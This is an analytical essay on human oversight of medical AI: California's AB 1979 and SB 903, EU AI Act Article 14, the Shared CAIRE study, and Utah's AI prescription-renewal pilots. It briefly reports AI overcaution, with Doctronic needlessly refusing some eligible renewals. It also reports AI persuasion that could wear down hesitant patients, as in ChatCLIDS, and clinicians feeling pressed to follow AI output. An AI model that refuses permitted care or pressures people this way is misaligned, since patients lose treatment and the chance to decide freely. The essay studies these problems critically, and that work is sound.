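AB 1979, which takes effect in January 2027, covers medical care generally and applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices. It became weaker as it went through the legislature. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the April version barred clinical decisions based solely on AI output and required a professional to exercise independent judgement when approving any decision based on AI output. That spring, Farouk (2026), in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, asked legislators on behalf of the California Hospital Association to vote no, though he too described AI as a tool to use "with clinicians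 at the forefront". By July, according to the board, the bill required only reasonable steps to ensure that a professional "retains the ability" to exercise independent judgement.

That wording survived into the final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes the law under the heading "The Clinician Makes the Final Call" and reports that providers must ensure a clinician exercises judgement, but the law doesn't go that far. A hospital whose doctors accepted every recommendation without reading it would have broken the April version. It might comply with the final version if the doctors could have refused the recommendations and the software wasn't in effect doing licensed work by itself.

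A nurse who might lose her job for rejecting an AI output has little freedom to reject it. The Tübingen essay sets three conditions for doctors to exercise judgement alongside AI: enough information about the tool, enough skill to weigh its output, and the freedom to depart from it when they have good reason. A companion bill, AB 2575, addressed the third condition. Holland & Knight reports that it would have banned retaliation against workers for following or rejecting an AI output. An April version would also have required employers to tell staff that they could override the software, according to the California State Assembly's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought the state's labour commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. His objection to the choice of enforcer is fair, but the veto leaves clinicians without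 the bill's protection.

### The veto of SB 903

SB 903 would have gone further than AB 1979 by requiring approval in psychotherapy. It passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), but Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), required a licensed professional to review and approve any use of AI to make therapeutic decisions, produce diagnoses or treatment plans, detect emotions, or perform triage or screening. It allowed AI to hold a therapeutic conversation without that approval only if federal regulators had cleared the AI for that purpose and it complied with federal health privacy law.

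Legislators had already softened the bill. The June version banned AI from detecting emotions or assessing how urgently someone needed care, with no exception for review, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026). Therapists' and psychologists' associations sponsored the bill, but the committee lists the California Medical Association as an opponent, so clinicians disagreed about how much approval they should have to give.

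In his veto message, quoted by the National Law Review, Newsom objected that the bill would limit clinicians' use of tools, including by "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval". He also thought its definitions were broad enough to harm tools not meant to replace psychotherapy.

The objection was accurate, but it might make the bill sound more restrictive than it was. Under one exemption, software could give someone a standard depression questionnaire, add up the answers and send the score to a therapist without prior approval. The software could report a score of 14 out of 27, for example. A clinic with a long waiting list would find it more useful to know whether the person should be seen this week or next month, but a professional would have to approve that conclusion first.

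How much approval matters depends on the kind of mistake the software could make. If it moves someone up the queue unnecessarily, it uses an appointment somebody else could have had. If it sends a suicidal person to the back, she may die waiting. The second risk is already a concern in California. Jefferson Public Radio's *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice* (2026) reports that the National Union of Healthcare Workers, another sponsor of the bill, has filed a complaint with state regulators over Kaiser Permanente's alleged use of an algorithm to triage mental health patients. A narrower bill could let software speed up a patient's care without approval but require approval before it delays or denies care. That would meet much of Newsom's objection while keeping a person involved where a mistake does most harm. Newsom invited a narrower version, and the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla,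 has promised to reintroduce it in the session that begins in December.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, which include much medical software, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite good evidence against it. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

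Article 14 doesn't require a clinician to approve each output of a medical AI system. A hospital could let outputs take effect automatically if trained staff monitored the system and could step in, though other laws might forbid that. In this respect, Article 14 is closer to AB 1979 than to Colorado's law. It is stricter about design, because a right to override is of little use to a clinician if the screen doesn't show what they need to know.

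The duties don't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside body's assessment before sale. They will apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to AI for emergency patient triage, which the Act lists separately as high-risk.

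### Too few clinicians, too little time

Both sides of California's dispute over SB 903 agree that clinicians are scarce. EIN Presswire's *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products*, a release supporting the bill, estimates that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. TechNet, a technology industry group that opposed the bill, told Jefferson Public Radio that every county in the state had a shortage and that the bill put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of tools that help people reach care faster.

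The bottleneck is a serious problem for this position. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites early studies in which therapy chatbots had roughly half the effect of standard therapy with a person, which is still considerably better than six months on a waiting list. But the benefits appeared mostly in people with low to moderate problems, and experts urge more caution with adolescents and people in extreme distress. The evidence therefore supports relaxing the approval rule for milder cases more than abandoning it.

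Leah, the teenager with the wellbeing app, is a harder case. If SB 903 had become law and had covered her app, her 12% score would probably have counted as screening, and a professional would have had to approve it before the app acted on it. But at one in the morning, her counsellor is asleep. The bill let software recommend talking to a licensed professional if a user described serious mental health concerns, so the app could still have suggested that if Leah had written openly about how she felt. If the score came from subtler signs, the app might have had to wait until morning. Anyone who wants clinicians to have the final say would have to accept either putting a clinician on call overnight or letting software take a few cautious steps without one, as Utah's pilots do in other areas of care.

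Even where there are enough clinicians to approve AI results, they may not have time to read them. Suppose a counsellor has to approve 90 AI screening results a day. At five minutes each, that takes seven and a half hours, which is her whole working day. At thirty seconds each, it takes 45 minutes. That is much easier for a manager to schedule, but nobody can weigh a stranger's risk of suicide in thirty seconds. The records would contain 90 approvals either way, and the counsellor would be the obvious person to blame if one of them went wrong.

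Training is also limited. The Office of Senator Padilla reports that 80% of members in an American Psychiatric Association survey were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lacked adequate training in AI. A counsellor who doesn't know where a tool tends to fail can't make good use of even five minutes to check its output.

Clinics can test whether their reviewers are checking results carefully. They could mix a few results with known errors into the daily pile, count how many the reviewers catch, and correct the rest before anyone acts on them. If a reviewer approves nearly all of these flawed results, the clinic should give her fewer cases and more time, or decide openly which results can go out without review.

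## The case for deciding together, with AI as a source of information

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, think problems start when AI software makes its recommendation before the doctor has heard what the patient wants. In what they call the standard model, a program reads a patient's electronic records and recommends a treatment, and the clinician accepts it or makes her own decision. Their example is a program that recommends starting insulin for diabetes. The patient can influence whether the doctor accepts this recommendation, but not what the program recommends. If the doctor rejects it after hearing what the patient wants, she is more or less back to working without AI.

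Suppose the patient drives a lorry. In Britain, drivers who start insulin must meet stricter medical requirements to keep a lorry licence, because of the risk of low blood sugar. He would accept somewhat higher blood sugar to protect his job. He also skips lunch on long routes, which makes insulin riskier for him. The program made its recommendation without information about this preference or his skipped meals.

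Doctors have more options than accepting or rejecting AI advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of clinicians who thought aloud while using AI treatment advice, found that some ignored the advice, some accepted or rejected it as a whole, some always used part of it, and some "negotiated" by following certain parts and adjusting others. But a doctor can negotiate in this way without giving the patient any say in the decision.

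### Other ways to use the software

Lawton and colleagues suggest that the program could instead predict what would happen under each treatment, highlight the most relevant data, or join the conversation. The clinician would still make the final decision in all three designs.

Predictions might show the lorry driver and his doctor that insulin gives him an 80% chance of reaching his target blood sugar within a year, compared with 55% for extra tablets. They might also show that the risk of dangerously low blood sugar is 4% on insulin and 1% on tablets (all figures are invented). He can then say whether the better control is worth the risk to his licence. *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation* (2026) describes one such tool, which scores alternative treatments side by side. Experts in gynaecological cancer who reviewed its reports thought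 the comparison particularly valuable for shared decision-making, though patients might find the scores harder to use than the experts did.

These predictions are hard to get right. Doctors tend to give insulin to people whose diabetes is already severe, so a program that simply learned from past records might wrongly show insulin as a cause of heart attacks. The developer also chooses which outcomes appear on the screen, and might leave out effects on driving.

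Highlighting data is a simpler task for software, and many radiology programs already do it. *AInsight* (2025) presents a prototype that listens to a consultation and displays relevant information with its sources, but its developers tested it on simulated dialogues that they read aloud themselves.

In a three-way conversation, the program might ask the driver what worries him about insulin and explain its reasoning to both him and his doctor. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI* tests part of this idea in mental health, using patients simulated by software. The program being tested interviews them about their history and recommends an antidepressant.

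A program that can draw out a patient's worries can also persuade him to dismiss them. In *ChatCLIDS* (2025), an AI system tries to persuade simulated patients with diabetes to adopt automated insulin delivery. These patients rate their readiness from 1 to 10, where 10 means ready to try an insulin pump. By that measure, the program would succeed if it wore down a hesitant patient, even one with good reasons to hesitate.

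*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes another design, AI Consult, which reviews every visit at Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of clinics, but interrupts the clinician only when it detects a material risk. Each warning gives a colour for severity, a reason and an action to consider. This leaves the clinician more time for the patient, but it doesn't give the patient any part in interpreting the warning.

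### The Shared CAIRE study

Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, report on Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation), a study that compared several of these designs. It recruited 21 clinicians from British hospitals, ranging from specialty trainees to consultants. They had to decide whether to start a patient on insulin in the diabetes scenarios, and whether to advise a caesarean in the obstetric ones. Each clinician worked through three scenarios in two hours, using three of six models of decision support. Thirteen actors played patients across 53 consultations.

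The researchers simulated the AI by writing its outputs in advance and displaying them in a mock patient-record system. In each specialty, they made its recommendation agree with clinical guidance in one scenario, contradict the guidance in another, and oversimplify an ambiguous case in the third. Afterwards they interviewed the clinicians, surveyed the actors, and collected 81 transcript reviews from 27 outside clinicians.

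| Model | What the AI does | What clinicians did or said |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No AI | Nothing | One felt freer and found the decision easier |
| 2. Recommendation only | Recommends a treatment, which the clinician accepts or replaces after talking to the patient | One disliked getting a "black and white" answer to a grey question, and kept second-guessing their own judgement |
| 3. Information only | Shows risks and other relevant data | Generally the favourite. Several liked having figures to hand, and one liked showing them to patients |
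| 4. Information and recommendation | Shows the data and recommends a treatment | One said it ignored a woman's trauma from her last delivery |
| 5. AI agrees a decision with the patient | Talks to the patient, then asks the clinician to sign off or arrange a consultation | Every clinician called the patient in |
| 6. AI talks to the patient first | Gives the clinician the conversation, context and a recommendation before the consultation | Some found the conversation too long to search through. One felt pressed to start insulin |

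The result for Model 5 is the most striking because it shows what clinicians did, not just what they liked. The researchers had called Model 5 the "efficiency" model, but it saved no consultations. Clinicians thought they would be held responsible for the decision, so they wanted to see the patient. They might behave differently with a full waiting room and a tool they had used for a year.

The preference for Model 3 is harder to interpret. Clinicians complained that recommendations left out patients' wishes and circumstances, which supports the case against the standard model. But removing the recommendation didn't always give the clinician a larger role. One clinician described feeling like a "vessel" for passing on facts in two consultations, one of which used Model 3.

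The scripts may also have favoured Model 3. When the AI made recommendations, they were wrong or incomplete in two out of three scenarios, and doctors would soon lose patience with any adviser who did this. Model 3 made no recommendations, so it had fewer chances to annoy people.

In one diabetes scenario involving a lorry driver, the AI's advice matched clinical guidance. A clinician using Model 6 felt under pressure to start insulin and would otherwise have continued with changes to diet and exercise. In their white paper, Lawton and colleagues present this as a sign of "algorithmic deference", the tendency to follow software against one's own judgement. But the pressure was apparently towards the treatment the guidance supported. The clinician's discomfort isn't enough to establish whether that pressure was harmful, because the answer depends on what the patient wanted.

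The white paper makes seven recommendations:

1. AI tools should give clinicians information and not recommendations, at least until liability law changes.
2. Governments should reform product liability before AI tools recommend treatments.
3. AI companies should train clinicians and tell them about each tool's purpose, data, limits and thresholds.
4. Nobody should treat an AI tool as a senior colleague to whom clinicians ought to defer.
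5. Clinicians should decide, with guidance, when to tell patients about AI.
6. Developers should design tools together with the people who will use them.
7. Tools should show enough for clinicians to check an output without distracting them from the patient.

The fifth recommendation fits poorly with deciding together. In 41 of the 53 consultations, the actors said the clinician hadn't told them about any AI, although that total seems to include a few consultations that didn't use AI. Most of the actors didn't mind. But if the driver doesn't know that his risk figure came from software, he has no reason to mention that it can't have taken his lunches into account.

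The study can't show which model leads to better decisions. The outside reviewers thought that only 10% of consultations fell below expectations, and they agreed with the outcome in 73% of reviews, but the white paper gives these figures for all the models together. Only 6% of the reviews, or about five, covered consultations without AI. No clinician tried all six models, and the actors' own health was not at stake. A charitable arm of the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against negligence claims, paid for the study, and this may help explain its focus on clinicians' burdens. ICT&health's *Generative AI improves decision-making in general practice* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI support improved doctors' decisions, though not patients' health in the short term.

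### What patients know

The lorry driver's wish to keep his licence is a preference, but his habit of skipping lunch is a fact that changes his risk whatever he prefers. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop* argues that discussions of shared decision-making have paid too much attention to patients' preferences and too little to the facts they can contribute. It draws on Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, in which people reason together as "fellow workers" who make claims that others can question. Under this approach, which the paper calls co-reasoning, doctors should help patients to express informed wishes, and patients should also help doctors to think.

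This matters most when a program's output contradicts what a patient says about the facts. The paper mentions programs that predict whether someone will misuse opioid painkillers. Suppose a woman in severe pain gets a high score but says she has never misused a drug. Her doctor could treat this only as a preference for getting the prescription, but treating it as evidence gives the doctor a reason to check what produced the score. The woman may be lying, but the score may also be wrong, and the doctor won't find out by assuming the software is right.

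Patients can help even if they know no medicine. When the driver asks why he needs insulin, his doctor has to find a reason beyond the program's output, and she may notice that she doesn't have one. The paper presents this as a possible way to reduce automation bias, citing research showing that people reason more carefully if they know they will have to explain themselves but don't know which reasons they will need.

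But the same paper reports that earlier attempts to reduce automation bias by making users more accountable had little success. It argues that a conversation puts a different, more dynamic kind of pressure on the doctor. That is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by giving doctors some wrong AI outputs, having actors playing patients ask for reasons in half of the consultations, and counting how often the doctors followed the software in each half.

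The paper also responds to the objection that co-reasoning is too demanding for patients, many of whom are frightened, exhausted or unable to think clearly. It says that doctors should fit co-reasoning to the circumstances, including the need for efficiency. This is sensible but concedes a lot, since a clinic with ten-minute appointments could use it to justify doing almost no co-reasoning. The paper is more convincing when it denies that co-reasoning would make patients liable for bad outcomes, because asking a patient for her reasons is different from punishing her if they turn out to be poor.

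### AI as a third wheel

In *A “Third Wheel” Effect in Health Decision Making Involving Artificial Entities*, Triberti, Durosini and Pravettoni (2020) suggest three ways that adding AI could make a conversation between doctor and patient worse. Decisions could stall while the doctor tries to understand and explain the AI's advice. Symptoms such as a vague feeling of being unwell could lose their meaning when doctors force them into the software's categories. And patients could become unsure whether the doctor or the AI is in charge.

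Triberti and colleagues say they are speculating and have no data. Shared CAIRE offers a little support for their speculation. One clinician worried that some colleagues would address the computer and forget to look at the patient. A member of the study's patient panel said that if a machine contradicted the doctor, they would lose confidence "all round". These are fears, not measured effects, but they are reasons to test whether patients say more or less when the consultation becomes a three-way conversation.

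### When they cannot agree

Some disagreements remain even after a good conversation. Triberti and colleagues imagine a hospital tumour board, the group of specialists who plan a patient's cancer treatment, in which only half the members agree with the AI. Macri and Roberts (2023), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care*, offer a five-part guide to shared decisions involving AI. Clinicians first ask themselves questions about the tool, then check that they and the patient understand the illness in the same way, explore the patient's values, review the options (including AI and its alternatives), and finally work with the patient to identify the course that best fits her values. The last part assumes that they can find one. Macri and Roberts had not yet tried the guide in practice.

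Shared CAIRE included a case in which the AI had recommended insulin to a pregnant woman, against clinical guidance. A clinician using Model 6 thought the recommendation relied on the wrong investigation, and felt it would be necessary to "backpedal" from a decision the woman seemed to have already made with the AI. If she had stuck to that decision, the AI's agreement should not have settled the matter, because software has nothing at stake and no right to a say, but she could reasonably have asked why she should believe the clinician instead.

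A workable rule would depend on what they disagree about:

- If she refuses insulin, her refusal stands, provided she has the capacity to decide.
- If she wants insulin and the doctor thinks it would harm her, the doctor need not prescribe it but should help her get another opinion.
- If both options are medically reasonable, her preference should decide, because what remains in dispute is mostly how she wants to live.
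- If she can't take part and there is no time to find someone who can speak for her, the doctor should act.

Under each part of this rule, one person ends up with the authority to decide. Deciding together is therefore mainly a view about how people should reach a decision, and when they can't reach one, it has to borrow from the other positions. For example, all of Lawton and colleagues' designs leave the final decision to the clinician. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop* accepts that some conflicts will remain, and supports hospital bodies in which patients and staff agree on policies for using AI. Such a body could decide in advance whether a hospital should use an opaque system, but it couldn't settle the pregnant woman's treatment that afternoon.

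This doesn't defeat the case for deciding together. Most consultations probably never reach deadlock, and how people talk beforehand affects how many do. Who decides in a deadlock also affects the conversation. A doctor has to persuade her patient if she knows he can refuse, but she can stop listening if she knows the final decision is hers. Anyone who wants decisions to be shared should therefore care who makes the final decision.

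### Consumer chatbots

When Leah, the teenager with the wellbeing app, messages it at one in the morning, she has no clinician to decide with. She can ask the app why it suggested she call someone, but the explanation comes from the same system that made the suggestion. A doctor can go back to the evidence when a patient asks a question, while the app may only produce a more persuasive message.

Adults may not get much help from reasoning with a chatbot either. Bangor University's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 people online read medical scenarios, such as a young man developing a severe headache after a night out, and chose what to do. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, people using one of three chatbots identified relevant conditions in about a third of cases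 and the right action in less than 44%. They did no better than people who used other sources, such as an internet search. The chatbots were older than those people use now, so the figures may be out of date, but users would still have to give a newer model the relevant details.

If Leah agreed, her app could save a summary for her to go through with her counsellor the next day. She would then have someone to reason with, but not in time for a decision she had to make that night.

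## The case for letting AI systems act within set limits

If a person has to approve every decision, patients wait whenever no one is available. Supporters of delegation think this waiting often does more harm than the system's mistakes would. They propose that people set in advance which drugs, patients and conditions the software may handle, and that it pass everything else to a clinician.

### What waiting costs

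Owen, an invented patient in rural Utah, takes amlodipine for high blood pressure. On a Friday evening he has two tablets left and no refills, and his doctor retired in the spring. Since January 2026, patients like him have been able to use Doctronic, whose AI system handles prescription renewals under an agreement with the state. The software checks Owen's identity, reads a photograph of his pill bottle and looks up his prescription in a national pharmacy database. It then asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, recent illnesses and his other medicines. It recommends a renewal if his answers fit the guidelines; otherwise, a doctor takes over. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an account by the law firm Dinsmore, puts the price at $4.

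Many people in Utah would find AI prescription renewal useful. A policy memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) cites estimates that 22.1% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and that failing to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of this failure to friction in getting a prescription. Faster renewals couldn't prevent nearly as many as 30% of those deaths, or 37,500 a year, because Pavelle's figure includes people who can't afford their medicine.

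Utah already lets a pharmacist dispense an emergency refill of a drug like Owen's, usually 30 days' worth, without a prescriber's authorisation. The office cites this as a precedent for renewing prescriptions on limited information. Owen could therefore get through the weekend without AI, so the benefit to him is mainly in the months after that.

Software can also be more consistent than clinicians. It can ask Owen about dizziness as reliably at midnight as at nine in the morning, whereas a covering clinician working through a queue of refill requests may barely look at his recent tests. The fair comparison is with that hurried approval, because few patients get a careful appointment for every renewal. But if the software fails to ask about dizziness, it puts every user at risk, not just one doctor's patients.

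### Deferring to a more accurate system

The philosophers Bjerring and Busch examine a more ambitious argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021). Doctors ought to rely on the best evidence they can get, which is why a GP defers to a radiologist about a scan. If an AI system became more accurate than doctors at some task, they would have at least a provisional duty to bring their verdicts into line with its output. A supporter of delegation can go further and argue that if the doctor ought to follow the system every time, waiting for her approval only delays the patient's care.

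Suppose a program is right about 95 in 100 prescription renewals and a doctor is right about 90. If the program's five mistakes look just like its other cases, the doctor will do more harm than good by overruling it on a hunch. But if four of the five involve patients who have just left hospital, she could handle renewals for all such patients and leave the rest to the program. If she made no mistakes with this group, there would be one mistake overall instead of five. So a program can be better than doctors on average and still need a doctor for certain patients who are easy to identify in advance. This supports setting limits on the program more than it supports having a doctor approve every case.

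Bjerring and Busch themselves worry about deferring to AI. They expect the most advanced systems to be too complex for doctors to understand, so a doctor who follows one can't explain its reasons to her patient or properly deliberate with them. This is a serious objection when Alice is choosing between chemotherapy and palliative care, but it matters less for Owen, who settled on amlodipine with a doctor years ago and wants to carry on. Renewals are therefore a sensible place to try delegation, although people's priorities change there too. A woman may have decided that her antidepressant is no longer worth its effect on her sex life, and software that only checks whether the drug is working would miss this.

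### Accuracy and explanation

Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that an AI system's proven accuracy can matter more than an explanation of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still use lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding why it helps. Medicine's theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so a convincing explanation doesn't guarantee that a treatment works.

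*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model trained on hospital records that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because doctors had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have discharged some of the patients in most danger. Researchers spotted the problem because they could read the model's rules.

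London can reply that the model had only proved accurate at describing past patients, and that a hospital needs evidence about its intended use, such as a trial of sending patients home, which would have exposed the flaw. That's right, but such a trial would have harmed some patients, and reading the model's rules revealed the flaw without that harm. Patients also need explanations to contest errors in their own cases, however accurate the system is on average.

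London's argument applies only to well-tested systems. Researchers have put aspirin and lithium through many controlled trials. Utah's pilots are meant to gather comparable evidence about AI, so their supporters can't yet claim proven accuracy.

### Doctronic's renewals

Utah's AI office can set aside a state rule for one company for a limited time, if the regulator for that field agrees. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, Doctronic's AI may renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a drug or change a treatment plan. Doctors step back in three phases:

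1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, the AI sends renewals directly and a doctor reviews each one afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals every month.

Delegation only begins in the second phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since tightened the first phase, so that each group of drugs needs 250 renewals before it can advance. This is an improvement because Doctronic's list of about 190 drugs includes both vitamin D and apixaban, a blood thinner. Under a single count for all drugs, easy vitamin renewals could have allowed the AI to start renewing blood thinners when doctors had checked few of those renewals.

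The list leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and, according to the office's memo, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion seems incomplete, because the same memo proposes that patients on blood thinners have current laboratory results on file before a renewal, and that patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, have a blood test on file within 30 days of their first refill.

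In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a reviewer wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and at least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time. Reviewers thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases where it didn't recommend renewal. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review.

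For every 1,000 requests, these percentages give:

| | Reviewer agreed with the AI | Reviewer did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI did not | 193 | 87 | 280 |

The AI and the first reviewer therefore agreed on about 848 requests, or 85%. Slides from the State of Utah describe the system's caution as good, but needless refusals also do some harm. Some of the 87 patients might give up and stop taking their tablets, which is the problem the programme is meant to reduce. In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a reporter describes being refused a normally eligible drug and transferred to a doctor. The reporter had refilled the prescription recently and declined it, so that refusal did little harm.

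Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. This would help some of the 87, but could also let through some of the 193 whom the reviewers thought the AI was right to stop. The company has a financial reason to favour approval, since Axios reports that refused patients can get a free video consultation with a doctor. This is hard to reconcile with the state's claim that companies gain nothing by passing fewer cases to doctors.

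After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the cases where its AI and doctors disagreed as posing, at worst, minor to moderate risk. An outside red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, had identified potential vulnerabilities when users deliberately misuse it. The office said that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops, rules the software can't override, prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. The hard stops offer some reassurance about opioids, but less about an ordinary patient who lies about her symptoms because she is desperate to keep a drug that isn't controlled. The office also said that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

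### What agreement with doctors can show

Utah relies heavily on concordance, the share of cases in which the AI's decision matches the reviewing doctor's. One problem is that the rate in a sample can differ from the true rate by chance. If a doctor agrees with 95 of 100 decisions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%, because a rate well outside that range would rarely produce such a result.

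A larger sample narrows the range, but a high concordance rate is still easy to get when nearly every request is routine. If 96 of 100 patients ought to have their prescriptions renewed, a rule that renews every prescription without asking anything will agree with a perfect doctor 96% of the time while catching none of the four who might come to harm. If "too cautious" means that the reviewer would have renewed, reviewers favoured renewal in about 742 of the 1,000 requests above, so Doctronic's AI did better than this rule, matching reviewers 85% of the time rather than 74%. It would be more useful to know what share of the dangerous requests the AI stops, and what share of the safe ones it holds up, than to know the concordance rate.

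A decision can be wrong even when the reviewer agrees with the AI, because Doctronic's reviewers judged each case on the information that the AI had gathered. If the software never asks whether Owen has fainted, he may not mention it, and the reviewer will then approve the same bad renewal, which would count as a success.

The rise from 91% to 97% is also less impressive than it looks. Second doctors reviewed only the disagreements, so their opinions could only raise the figure. If they had also reviewed the 655 agreed renewals, they would probably have objected to some of them.

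State of Utah slides report that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is decent evidence that the AI decides much as a doctor does, but doctors can share a bad habit. In an earlier study of 500 urgent-care consultations, which Doctronic's founders co-wrote and its proposal to the state cites, the AI's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans matched in 99.2%. So they often agreed on treatment even when their main diagnoses differed. Finding out whether patients do well requires following them, for example by comparing their blood pressure, missed doses and hospital admissions with those of people who renew prescriptions in the usual way.

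### The dispute with the doctors

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter that strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board's chair, Alan Smith, says in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that he and his colleagues learned of the programme from news reports of its launch. That complaint about procedure bears on the programme's legitimacy. The board also feared that the AI would come to authorise refills without enough clinical oversight.

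The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal. It added that the AI has to pass complex cases to a doctor and that the state can cancel the pilot at any time. This was a good reason not to panic in April, but it didn't address the board's main fear, which was about the later phases. Phase one is meant to find out whether the doctor can stop reviewing every renewal.

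In its memo of 6 May, the state engages with the medicine much better. The office concedes that missing records matter most in managing chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's patients need. It considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or hold a free video appointment first, but only recommended these to patients because a strict rule would shut out many people without a regular doctor. It also proposed questions about bleeding before every blood thinner refill, along with a doctor's visit at around day 90, and the removal of flecainide, a heart rhythm drug. By October the state had taken flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, off the list. The board now has a working group that reviews pilots with the office.

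The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, wrote to the board in June, arguing that concordance alone doesn't show that a tool is safe to use independently, and that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. It wants the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is independent evidence that they are safe, effective and fair.

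The college is right about concordance. Its demand for proof in advance is harder to meet, because some evidence about how a system performs without prior approval can come only from letting it act without that approval. But Utah could learn a lot beforehand by following up phase one patients and having actors request renewals while describing symptoms that should prevent them. The second phase then looks like a reasonable intermediate step for low-risk drugs, because a doctor who catches a mistaken allergy tablet renewal the next day has usually caught it in time, though a day may be too long with a blood thinner.

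According to ABC News, the company expected in July to move to automated renewals soon. Federal regulators could intervene, but *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to. The pilot's first term ran until October 2026, and the office treats any continuation as a new decision.

### Legion Health and the October pilots

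Utah has since approved four more pilots. The October announcements appear in reports by FOX 13 News and HealthDay (2026).

| Company | What the AI may do | Condition for less review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common drugs | 250 renewals in each drug group and the state's approval | First term ran to October 2026 |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Over 98% agreement on 250 requests, then over 99% on 1,000 | Agreement announced by April 2026 |
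| August AI | Renew about 148 drugs for chronic conditions | Regulators' written approval | Announced October 2026 |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose milder acne and prescribe eight creams and gels | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops | Open since 5 October 2026 |
| Expect Fitness | Assess pelvic floor problems and provide exercises | Regulators' written approval | Announced October 2026 |

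Legion's AI can renew antidepressants such as SSRIs but not antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or any controlled substance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the AI to pass a patient to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. If a patient hides suicidal thoughts from the chatbot, a doctor who reads the conversation afterwards won't see them either, so the rate at which doctors agree with the AI doesn't measure how often this happens.

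Legion's numerical conditions are much stricter than Doctronic's original agreement, which made concordance a benchmark but set no minimum. If the two companies count agreement in the same way, Doctronic's 91% and the 97% would both have failed Legion's first test, which allows at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests. A system with a true agreement rate of only 98% would have about a 44% chance of passing that test by luck, but less than a 1% chance of passing the second, which allows nine disagreements in 1,000. The second test is much better at catching such a system, but by then the AI is already sending prescriptions to pharmacies.

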